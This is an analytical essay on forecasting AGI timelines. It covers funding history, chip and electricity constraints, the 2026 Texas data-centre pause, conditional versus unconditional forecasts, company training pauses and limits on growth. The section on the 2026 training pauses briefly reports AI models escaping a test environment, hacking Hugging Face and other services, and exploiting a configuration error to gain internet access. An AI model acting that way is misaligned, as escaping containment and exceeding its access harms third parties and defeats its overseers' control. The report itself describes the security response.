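The recovery began in 1983, when the British government launched the Alvey programme in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, and Edinburgh's AI staff grew rapidly. Effort rose because of a foreign rival's plans, and Lighthill's critics did not first have to win the argument about difficulty.

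#### The American cuts

Some of the American cuts to AI funding in the 1970s had a cause separate from AI's results. The defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) provided most of the country's support for AI, and in 1973 Congress barred it from funding work that wasn't directly related to military needs. In *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh traced this restriction to Vietnam-era worries that the military had too much power over university research. AI labs could therefore have lost funding even if their research had been going well.

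The agency's speech-recognition programme ended for a reason closer to the British one. According to the National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, the agency committed $3 million a year for five years from 1971 and intended to fund a further five. A system called HARPY came closest to the original goals and may have exceeded them. But nobody had worked out all the details of the tests in advance, and some researchers and agency managers thought the programme had failed. The agency didn't fund the second five years, but IBM and other companies went on investing in speech recognition. A forecaster would therefore have had to consider how many other funders shared the agency's bad verdict.

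Haigh went further and denied that the 1970s were an AI winter. Membership of SIGART, the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group, rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, or about 23% a year. He suspected that the best-known labs suffered most from any slowdown, and that their researchers shaped how the field remembered the period.

Membership is a loose measure of research, since people can join without doing any. But the figures show that whether effort rose or fell depends on how it is measured. It fell if measured by money at the leading labs but rose if measured by the number of people, in which case the loss of grants and equipment counts as a worsening of their working conditions. Haigh placed the real winter later. In another Communications of the ACM column, he described a government-funded bubble in the 1980s around expert systems, programs that apply rules based on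 specialists' knowledge, followed by a two-decade slump.

### Chips and electricity in 2026

The shortage of memory chips in 2026 looks like a clear example of a condition. Manufacturers decide how many chips to make, and when memory costs more, a developer can buy fewer servers with the same budget. If memory makes up 30% of a server's price and the price of memory doubles, the server costs 30% more, so the same budget buys 23% fewer servers.

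A single developer can change its effort while the price of memory stays fixed, but the whole industry can't, because developers' combined orders contribute to the shortage. If all developers doubled their spending but manufacturers could supply only 20% more memory, the number of new servers could rise by only 20%, assuming each needs the same amount of memory. Each dollar would then buy 40% less than before. One developer might still double its own order by outbidding the others. A forecaster interested in the largest training run can therefore separate effort from conditions more easily than one interested in the industry's total computing power.

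Export controls on AI chips are also a condition for the developers they restrict. The American government decides which chips Chinese companies may buy, so a Chinese company gets less computing power for the same budget. But the rivalry behind the controls may also lead both governments to spend more on AI. In that case, the rivalry both worsens conditions and raises effort, and the two effects partly cancel out. Treating conditions and effort as independent would then make a forecast for Chinese developers too wide, rather than too narrow as in the safety rule example. If the forecaster expects an American company to reach AGI first, the controls may not affect the X she cares about.

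A shortage of electricity can break the formula itself. Suppose a developer can pay for 3 gigawatts of data centres but the grid can supply only 2. Doubling the budget adds no computing power, so each dollar yields half as much. X is now the smaller of two amounts:

X = min(E × C, P)

P is the computing power that the available electricity can run, and E × C is what the budget could buy if electricity were plentiful. When P is smaller than E × C, extra spending has no effect. If the grid expands to 4 gigawatts, X rises by only half, because money becomes the limit again at 3. The limit is rarely this strict in practice, because a developer can often pay for its own generators. The shortage then works more like a higher price for computing power.

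#### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had audited all projects waiting to join. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026) lists his priorities as affordable energy, a reliable grid and enough water for local communities. Large users had asked for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centres. The state's record demand was 91 gigawatts, according to Casper (2026), in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*.

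Those requests are a poor measure of effort, because asking for power is much cheaper than building a data centre. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) warned landowners that a place in the queue doesn't guarantee that anything gets built. The deposits are better evidence. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most large users had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July to enter the first study under a new approval process. That is $50 million for a 1-gigawatt project.

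The governor imposed the pause and developers can't lift it, so it is a condition. It can also change while budgets stay the same. A developer with its financing in place can wait, generate all its own power on site, or build in one of about 50 Texas counties outside the main grid. According to the National Law Review, the order might not cover the last two options. But waiting delays construction, and generating power on site or building elsewhere may cost more, so the same budget is likely to buy less computing power by a given date.

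Effort and the pause are still not independent. The governor was responding to a flood of requests from developers who planned to build so much at once, so higher effort helped cause worse conditions. The pause can then reduce effort. The National Law Review advised lenders to allow for approval delays of unknown length and to release funds as projects reach milestones. If lenders follow this advice, some projects will get their money later, and others may not get it at all. A forecaster who treated the pause only as a delay in connecting finished buildings would miss this effect on funding.

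The grid operator, ERCOT, aimed to complete the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*). If a quarter of a developer's planned computing power were in Texas and that quarter arrived four months late, the developer's computing power would arrive one month late on average. That delay is much smaller than the uncertainty in any AGI timeline. The effect would be much larger if the pause lasted longer and other states copied it. Both would become more likely if developers kept asking for so much power.

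### When the split is worth making

A forecaster looking only a year or two ahead may not need to separate effort from conditions. If a developer has already ordered its chips and secured the electricity to run them, she can estimate X from those plans. The date doesn't depend on how much of X came from a bigger budget and how much from cheaper chips. By estimating X directly, she also avoids having to work out how effort and conditions affect each other.

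The split is useful when a forecaster expects effort and conditions to develop differently. Suppose training compute is growing about fivefold a year because spending grows 3.5-fold and computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold. At that rate, another thousandfold increase would take a little over four years. It would take about 20 years if spending levelled off while computing power per dollar kept growing, and five and a half if computing power per dollar levelled off while spending kept growing. She couldn't work out the effect of a plateau in spending from the fivefold figure alone.

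Effort and conditions can also respond to different policies. British AI in the late 1970s was short of money, so a government programme could revive it by paying for more staff. A fully funded data centre waiting for a grid connection in Texas needs a regulator's approval, which a larger research grant would do little to speed up. Some policies affect both, as the safety rule did. In that case, a forecaster should estimate the probability of the policy once and work out its effects on effort and conditions together.

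## Should a forecast include deliberate slowdowns?

Governments and AI companies can delay AGI on purpose. A forecaster can estimate when AGI will actually arrive, taking into account any pauses or bans (an *unconditional* forecast), or when it would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed it down (a *conditional* forecast).

Suppose she thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one. She also gives a slowdown a 30% chance. Her unconditional probability is

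0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% = 48%

The 60% and the 48% come from the same beliefs. If she published the first and a like-minded colleague published the second, readers would probably think they disagreed about the technology.

### What published forecasts assume

Forecasters don't always know which kind of forecast they are making. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had been unclear about whether its forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but the team hadn't thought much about the question, and some members had explicitly assumed no such slowdown. The team decided to make its future forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, because it thought this would be more informative than trying to account for the likelihood of various levels of slowdown.

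The new convention makes older forecasts harder to compare with newer ones. A member who had added a year for regulation would now remove it, making the forecast a year earlier without any news about AI. The team's forecasts became slightly earlier in August, and some of that change may come from the new convention rather than technical evidence.

Kwa also makes his prediction conditional. He predicts superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or is deliberately slowed. In his note for METR, a wall means that growth in computing power and labour slows, and also that nobody finds a better architecture and companies run out of new ways to turn resources into performance. Developers had already found several such ways, including longer pretraining and letting models reason for longer before answering. Kwa thought that even one or two more could keep progress going.

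A reader has to supply her own probabilities for the two exceptions. If she gives a wall a 20% chance and a deliberate slowdown an independent 30% chance, the chance of avoiding both is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. Even if Kwa is right about every future without a wall or a slowdown, superhuman AI researchers might then have little more than an even chance of arriving before 2036. The exceptions also overlap. A legal cap on computing power is a deliberate slowdown that would also produce part of what Kwa called a wall, so the reader should avoid counting it twice.

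Surveys and prediction sites differ in the same way. AI Impacts, a research project that has repeatedly surveyed AI researchers, asks them to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. The main AGI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, don't include this assumption. Somebody with the beliefs in the example above might therefore answer 60% in the survey and 48% on Metaculus. The two also define the milestone differently. AI Impacts asks about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while Metaculus uses a list of specific tests. A gap between their results could come from the assumption, the definition or a real disagreement about AI, and the published medians aren't enough to tell which.

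Researchers might interpret even the survey's assumption differently. A treaty limiting the size of training runs would leave most of science untouched, so one researcher might allow for it in a forecast while another excluded it as a disruption. The survey and the AI Futures Project may also exclude different events. A war that destroyed chip factories would clearly disrupt science, but it might not violate the AI Futures Project's condition, because developers could still go as fast as the remaining chips allowed.

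### Converting one forecast into the other

The calculation at the start of this section works for any date. If *s* is the chance of a slowdown,

P(AGI by t) = (1 − s) × P(AGI by t without a slowdown) + s × P(AGI by t with a slowdown)

With the numbers above, each ten-point increase in *s* lowers the unconditional probability by four percentage points. It is 56% at *s* = 10% and 36% at *s* = 60%.

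Medians need more care, because a forecaster can't just add an average delay to the conditional date. Halstead's August forecast for the AI Futures Project gives an Automated Coder a 60% chance by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, so his conditional median is before 2030. (The model gave 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident.) If there is a 30% chance of a slowdown that prevents an Automated Coder until after 2035, the unconditional probability reaches 50% only when the conditional one reaches 71%, since 0.7 × 71% is about 50%. If Halstead's probability rises in a straight line between his two dates, that happens near the end of 2032, so a 30% chance of a slowdown moves the median by about three years or more.

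The formula also requires the chance of AGI in futures where *no slowdown happens*. This can differ from the chance *if nobody could intervene*, because governments are more likely to step in when AI is advancing quickly. Suppose a forecaster thinks fast and slow technical progress are equally likely. If nobody could intervene, the chance of AGI by 2030 would be 90% with fast progress and 30% with slow progress, or 60% overall.

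A slowdown might instead occur in half of the fast futures and a tenth of the slow ones, which leaves its overall probability at 30%. AGI then arrives by 2030 in only 51% of the futures without a slowdown, because most of them are slow ones. If the chance with a slowdown is again 20%, the unconditional probability is 42%, rather than 48%. A forecast conditional on going as fast as is technically feasible corresponds to the 60% here, so using it directly in the formula would overestimate the probability of AGI by 2030. The forecaster can avoid this by doing the calculation separately for fast and slow futures.

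### The training pauses of 2026

Deliberate slowdowns became a practical concern in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed some of their own training.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
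| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

OpenAI's first pause followed an incident in July, when its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company used the time to secure its research environments and expand monitoring. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reported that smaller training runs then resumed while the largest planned one stayed on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

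In September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again and had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. It resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026) after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

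On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining from November to January to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human values and intentions). The delay didn't follow an incident. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller-scale research continued and was expected to make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

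#### How much do pauses like these delay AGI?

In the threshold model, AGI arrives six weeks later if useful input stops growing for six weeks. Anthropic's pause should delay it by less than that, because only part of its research stopped. The arrival date also depends on the first company to reach AGI. If Anthropic were four weeks ahead of its nearest rival and paused all its research for six weeks, the rival would take the lead and AGI would arrive only four weeks later. A company acting alone can therefore delay AGI by no more than its lead. Amodei noted that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

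Changes in the speed of research can easily outweigh delays of this size. According to WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of work achieve about as much as twelve weeks did then.

Outsiders also have trouble checking that a pause has happened. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post, pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original start date or would see the new one. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing ahead of a public share sale. The post considered some delay probably real, since a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, but the dates still came only from Anthropic. Forecasters therefore have little independent evidence for measuring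 the effect of such pauses.

By the end of 2026, AI was, strictly speaking, no longer advancing as fast as technically feasible, so the AI Futures Project's condition was already unmet. The slowdown amounted to only weeks, which hardly matters for a forecast whose uncertainty spans years, but a longer one would make the actual date very different from the forecast.

### Proposals for a longer slowdown

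More than 1,100 people signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which circulated among staff at leading AI companies. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter argued that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. It also argued that competition prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone.

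Amodei had a longer delay in mind than the pauses of 2026. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if companies used it to improve alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes this passage and sets out his plan:

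1. Companies give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei warned that some forms of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to pace itself.

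On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that legislation include "speed limits" to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. According to the Tech Trenches post, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, and Amodei wanted a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

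If developers need three more generations of models, and each has to wait 90 days before helping to build the next, this rule alone could delay AGI by 270 days, or about nine months. The real delay would probably be shorter, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. A delay of a year or two would therefore require more generations or additional limits.

OpenAI proposed a different measure of the pace, *perplexity*, which is how poorly a language model predicts text (lower is better). As thezvi described in *AI #196*, OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved over time, asked other companies to do the same and suggested using the measure to set a pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, attributed the idea to Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist.

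A forecaster has to know what a slowdown limits before she can estimate the chance of AGI under it. A cap on training compute would leave companies free to improve their methods, so effective compute could keep growing. A limit on perplexity would also cover gains from better methods, but it could miss improvements from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which may make a model better at tasks without making it better at predicting text.

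#### The American government's position

President Trump rejected the proposed slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, explained that Trump saw AI mainly as a contest with China. She described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought it was unlikely to pass significant safety legislation before a major incident.

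The administration did agree on some safety measures with companies. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the resulting milestones. The companies would hire external auditors by the end of December and have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. None of the listed milestones limits how fast the companies may improve their models.

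By December 2026, then, a forecaster had good reason to expect more pauses lasting weeks, but much less reason to expect an enforced slowdown lasting years. A single probability for "a slowdown" hides this difference. She might instead use three scenarios, here with made-up numbers:

| Slowdown | Chance of this scenario | Chance of AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Only pauses lasting weeks | 75% | 59% |
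| A coordinated delay of a year or two | 15% | 40% |
| A slowdown of many years | 10% | 5% |

Weighting the last column by the middle one gives 51%. If the government changed its position, she could move probability between the rows without reconsidering the technical forecast.

### Which forecast is more useful?

The AI Futures Project's convention has a practical advantage, because the people who study time horizons and algorithmic progress have no special knowledge of what Congress or the Chinese government will do. If they mix a guess about politics into their forecasts, a reader who disagrees with the guess can't easily remove it. Two technical forecasters can also compare conditional dates to see whether they disagree about AI itself.

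A government deciding whether to slow AI needs a conditional forecast too, one that estimates how soon AGI would arrive if the government did nothing and how much later if it acted. Suppose a forecaster predicts AGI in 2040 because they expect strict regulation. An official might read the late date as evidence that regulation isn't urgent and do nothing, although AGI would then arrive much sooner.

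The AI Futures Project uses its forecasts in roughly this way. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. He thought that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so an international agreement was probably necessary. Forecasting a world without a slowdown is consistent with arguing for one. But people who find Lifland's case persuasive, and expect governments to as well, shouldn't use his dates as predictions, because those dates are conditional on no slowdown.

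The unconditional date matters more for somebody who can't influence AI policy. Suppose a research group is considering a project that will finish in 2030 and be useful only if AGI hasn't arrived by then. The group will start it only if it is more likely than not to be useful. If the conditional chance of AGI by 2030 is 60% and the unconditional chance is 48%, the group should go ahead, because the project has a 52% chance of being useful. Using the conditional figure would lead the group to turn it down.

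Conditional forecasts are also hard to check once the condition has failed. If a forecaster predicts an Automated Coder in 2029 without a slowdown, and one arrives in 2031 after a two-year legal limit on training, she may have been right. To find out, others would have to estimate how long the limit delayed it. She can reduce this problem by defining a slowdown in advance, for example by excluding pauses of less than three months. She also has to decide whether ordinary safety work counts, since a company might take the time to fix a security flaw even if it cared only about speed.

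The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone can estimate the chance of a slowdown well enough to justify including it in a forecast. The events of 2026 give reason for caution about such estimates, since the heads of two leading AI companies called for a slower pace and the president dismissed the idea within days. But a planner who takes a date that assumes no slowdown and uses it unadjusted is in effect putting the chance of one at zero.

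A forecaster can serve both kinds of reader by publishing the conditional forecast, along with the chance of each kind of slowdown and the delay it would likely cause. Estimating the delay is partly a technical problem. In August, the AI Futures Project began explicitly simulating the leading developer's training run, which lets its model predict the effects of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. People who follow politics more closely could then estimate how likely those policies are.

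## Which factor matters most over long horizons?

Governments and companies can slow AI deliberately, and growth in effort can also slow when money, chips or researchers run short. Aird guessed that changes like these matter more in longer-range forecasts. In his reply to *My current framework for thinking about AGI timelines*, he doubted that interest in AI, or its funding or regulation, would change hugely over the next ten years if AI didn't become much more influential, though he found this very hard to judge. He could easily imagine large changes over the next fifty years.

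More time allows more to change, but somebody who is unsure about difficulty by a factor of a thousand might be less sure about difficulty than about growth, even when forecasting fifty years ahead. Whether Aird is right depends on how quickly errors about growth add up.

### How errors about growth add up

In the threshold model, a forecaster has to estimate the gap between useful input X and the required input D on a logarithmic scale. If her errors about X and D are unrelated, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances. (A variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how far off an estimate is likely to be.)

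Suppose her estimate of D has a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, whichever year she is forecasting. She also expects X to grow by one order of magnitude a year, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so annual growth of sixfold to sixteenfold wouldn't surprise her.

If the true rate differs from her guess by the same amount every year, the standard deviation of X after t years is 0.2t. Growth then accounts for this share of the total variance:

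(0.2t)² / (3² + (0.2t)²)

After 5 years, growth accounts for 1/10, or 10%, of the variance. After 15 years, the uncertainty about growth reaches three orders of magnitude, the same as the uncertainty about difficulty, so the two count equally. After 30 years it reaches six, and growth accounts for 36/45, or 80%, of the variance.

If her error each year is instead independent of the last, she guesses too high in some years and too low in others, so the errors partly cancel and the variance of X is only 0.04t. After 30 years that comes to 1.2, or 12% of the total. In an intermediate case, each error lasts five years before an unrelated one replaces it.

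| Years ahead | Growth's share if the error lasts | If it changes every five years | If it changes every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 2% |
| 15 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 30 | 80% | 40% | 12% |
| 50 | 92% | 53% | 18% |

Growth matters more over time in all three cases, as Aird expected. But it takes 15 years to matter as much as difficulty if the error about growth lasts, 45 years if the error changes every five years, and 225 years if it changes every year. Effort and conditions can dominate a forecast within a few decades only if errors about growth persist.

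Past growth in computing power suggests that errors in forecasting effort can accumulate. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, the computing power used to train AI models has grown more than fourfold a year since the deep-learning era began. Someone who had expected it to double each year would have fallen behind by a further factor of about two (0.3 orders of magnitude) in an average year.

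Errors about spending may stop growing once spending reaches a ceiling, though. Suppose two forecasters agree that the budget for the largest data centre can rise from $25 billion to at most $1 trillion. One expects it to double every year and the other expects it to triple, but both expect it to reach the ceiling within six years. After that, only cheaper computation and better methods can raise X, so errors about those matter more. If one forecaster expects a dollar to buy 1.4 times as much computation each year and the other expects 1.2 times, their estimates of computation per dollar will differ by a factor of about 100 after 30 years. Conditions could therefore account for more of the uncertainty than effort does in a very long forecast.

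### Investment since 2020

Aird made his guess in early 2020. Later that year, OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on the computing power to train GPT-3. In the LessWrong post *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) estimated that OpenAI's 2026 data centre in Abilene, Texas, would cost $22–28 billion to build.

These figures aren't directly comparable, because a data centre can be used for much more than one training run. In one projection, 80,000 Hours put the cost of a data centre at about ten times the cost of the final training run inside it. On that basis, the Abilene site could support a run costing about $2.5 billion, more than 500 times the cost of training GPT-3. OpenAI's staff also grew, from about 300 in 2021 to 3,000 by March 2025.

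None of this refutes Aird, who expected little change unless AI became much more influential. But that happened within six years, and by autumn 2026 customers were paying for frontier AI at a rate of about $100 billion a year. A forecaster who had used his guess as a reason to assume steady funding until 2030 would have been badly wrong.

Davidson's spending scenarios, published a year after Aird's comment, offer a rough check on the 0.2 in the calculation. His figures for 2036 are $100 million in the conservative case and $100 billion in the aggressive one. If spending had grown from GPT-3's level to those figures by the same percentage each year, the largest training run would have cost about $15 million by 2026 in the conservative case and $200 million in the aggressive one. To reach $2.5 billion by then, spending would have had to grow faster than in the aggressive case by nearly 0.2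 orders of magnitude a year, and faster than in the conservative case by nearly 0.4.

This is only one period, and Davidson didn't say that growth would be steady. Still, the assumed uncertainty of 0.2 doesn't look too high. After six years, the conservative case was off by 2.2 orders of magnitude, not far short of the three assumed for difficulty.

### Why growth may slow around 2030

The rapid growth since 2020 is itself a reason to doubt that effort can keep growing at this rate.

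#### Longer lead times

Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold increase in computing power all at once, because nobody knows what it would earn. In 2025, Epoch AI expected them to fund smaller increases, see how the resulting products sold and then decide whether to continue. How long they have to wait depends on the *lead time*, which runs from planning a new AI model to deploying it. Lead times grow with the size of the investment:

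| What the developer has to do | Investment in computing power | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Have a chip factory significantly upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new advanced chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

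Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. If the first tenfold increase takes one year, the second two and the third three, a thousandfold increase takes six years, compared with three if each took one year. OpenAI's computing power was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until around 2035.

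The estimate is rough. In one of its caveats, Epoch AI gave the increase as eight months instead of a year, and thought four months was plausible. Developers can also save time by seeking permits before raising the money. The AI company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is typical. The growth of training runs might not slow immediately either. Epoch AI thought it could continue at fivefold a year for another one or two years if companies used a larger share of their computing power for training.

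#### The limit on budgets

Nesov estimated that the computing power of the largest AI training system was growing about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Cheaper computation accounted for only about 1.4-fold a year, and higher spending for most of the rest. If costs kept rising at the same pace, one system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considered the first figure borderline plausible, but thought the second was probably impossible unless AI had crossed important capability thresholds by then.

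When budgets stop rising, only the 1.4-fold growth remains. Nesov calculated that computing power might grow 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

Commenters on the post questioned some of these numbers. If spending levelled off, chip companies might have to accept lower profits, which would make computing power cheaper. But by one reply's estimate, eliminating avoidable profit margins would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Continued budget growth would make more difference. If budgets rose by 10% a year after 2028, the second 2,000-fold increase would take about 18 years.

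The second increase might also achieve less than the first. Nesov calculated that a model with one efficient design would ideally train on 1,400 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) if it made full use of a $140 billion system. He thought developers might have to repeat 100 trillion tokens 14 times instead, which probably wouldn't work as well.

#### Chips, electricity and researchers

80,000 Hours argued that companies could afford to keep expanding if AI earned trillions of dollars, but might not find enough chips to buy. AI chips already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently, most of that capacity went to mobile phones, so AI companies could expand by taking a larger share. If AI's share doubles again, further growth will depend on new factories, which need lithography machines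 from a single company, ASML.

Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for world chip production to grow 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power for AI would grow about 50% a year, compared with recent growth of three- to fivefold a year. Electricity could become scarce too. AI chips may use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and ten times as many chips would need about 40%.

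Better methods also require more and more researchers. 80,000 Hours expected the supply of talent to last until the end of the decade and then tighten, unless AI could replace researchers by then. It estimated that if growth in both computing power and the research workforce slowed dramatically, progress that would have taken two years could take five to seven years.

Nesov's limit on spending is mainly a limit on effort, while the limit on chip supply is a condition. Under either one, computing power grows about 1.4- to 1.5-fold a year. If AI companies turn out to have trillions to spend, that would answer Nesov's argument, but chips would still be short, at least until manufacturers can expand.

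80,000 Hours concluded that either AGI arrives by around 2030 or progress slows significantly, though it acknowledged that this is a simplification and that AGI could also arrive after progress has slowed. Barring a major pause, its guide gave a 40% chance to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to a somewhat later arrival before 2036, and 30% to everything else. These figures imply that if the fast scenario fails, AGI still has an even chance of arriving before 2036. The guide warned that the percentages could easily move by 25 points depending on the day.

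### What a slowdown does to the hazard rate

Slower growth in training compute lowers the chance of AGI in any given year, even if estimates of difficulty don't change. Suppose a forecaster thinks each further tenfold increase in training compute has a 20% chance of being enough for AGI, if the previous ones weren't. If compute grows 3.55-fold a year, it gains 0.55 orders of magnitude annually, and the chance that AGI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, is about 12%. If growth slows to 1.4-fold, compute gains only 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and that chance falls to about 3%.

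Lifland's forecast for an Automated Coder has a similar shape. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, he gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two are more than fifty years apart.

These dates imply an average hazard rate for each period. Between the first two dates, the chance that no Automated Coder exists yet falls from 90% to 50% in five years, a hazard rate of about 11% a year. Between the last two, it falls from 50% to 10% in 52.5 years, a rate of about 3% a year. If the rate had stayed at 11%, Lifland's forecast would have reached 90% around 2046 instead of 2085. The 3% is an average over half a century, so his hazard rate may well be higher in the 2030s and lower in the 2070s.

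Slower growth in effort explains part of this long tail. When a reader asked whether another year of data should make the forecasts more certain, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that evidence that AGI will arrive later could make them less certain. Computing power and the workforce grow more slowly in the later years of its projection, so the same uncertainty about difficulty produces a wider range of arrival dates.

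But much of Lifland's tail comes from doubts about the model. The model alone gave a median of late 2030 and a 90% date of 2062, which implies a hazard rate of about 5% a year between those dates. He moved his dates later mainly because the model might have unknown flaws and because developers might run short of data.

Kokotajlo used the same model but expected a much shorter tail. His median for an Automated Coder was 2030, and he gave a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050. If AGI can't arrive before an Automated Coder, his hazard rate for the Automated Coder must average at least 10% a year over those two decades. The model takes its projections of computing power and staff as given, so the difference between the two forecasters' tails mostly reflects how hard they think the task is and how much they trust the model.

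#### Difficulty and growth together

A higher requirement causes a longer delay when growth is slow, and a slowdown causes a longer delay when the requirement is high:

| Extra compute AGI requires | At 3.55-fold a year | At 1.4-fold a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 6.8 years | 5 years |
| 1,000 times | 5.5 years | 21 years | 15 years |
| 100,000 times | 9 years | 34 years | 25 years |

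A severe slowdown in growth delays AGI by only a few years if AGI is nearly within reach, but by decades if it requires far more compute. The very late dates in a forecast therefore come mostly from futures in which AGI is hard to build and growth is also slow. To estimate the chance of those dates well, a forecaster needs to study both factors, even if one seems more important.

In a 2023 dialogue on LessWrong, Cotra and Kokotajlo estimated when AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away and Cotra's was 13. He thought the compute requirement was probably a few orders of magnitude lower than she did. He also thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before developers had used up the computing power they could get just by spending more. Cotra thought it more likely to arrive afterwards, when growth in computing power would depend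 on expanding the chip industry, which widened her range of dates. The dialogue's introduction suggests that these disagreements explained some of the gap between their estimates, but probably not most of it.

A third participant, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil, had a median forecast of 40 years. He gave a 50% chance that a compute-based model captured most of what mattered. If it didn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Better spending forecasts would do little to narrow that part of his uncertainty, because it is about which route leads to AGI.

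### Can developers keep up the pace?

One reply to the slowdown argument is that researchers keep finding new ways to turn computing power into better AI. According to 80,000 Hours, they have found a new one every year or two. When the gains from pretraining seemed to be fading in 2024, companies began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason, rewarding them for correct answers to problems such as math puzzles.

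In 2025, Nesov saw no public evidence that this method would keep working at much larger scales or far beyond competition mathematics and coding. It has since gone much further, at least in mathematics. The 80,000 Hours guide predicted in August 2025 that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had saturated even the hardest tier. But mathematical answers are unusually easy to check, so this success doesn't show that the method works equally well for long, poorly defined tasks.

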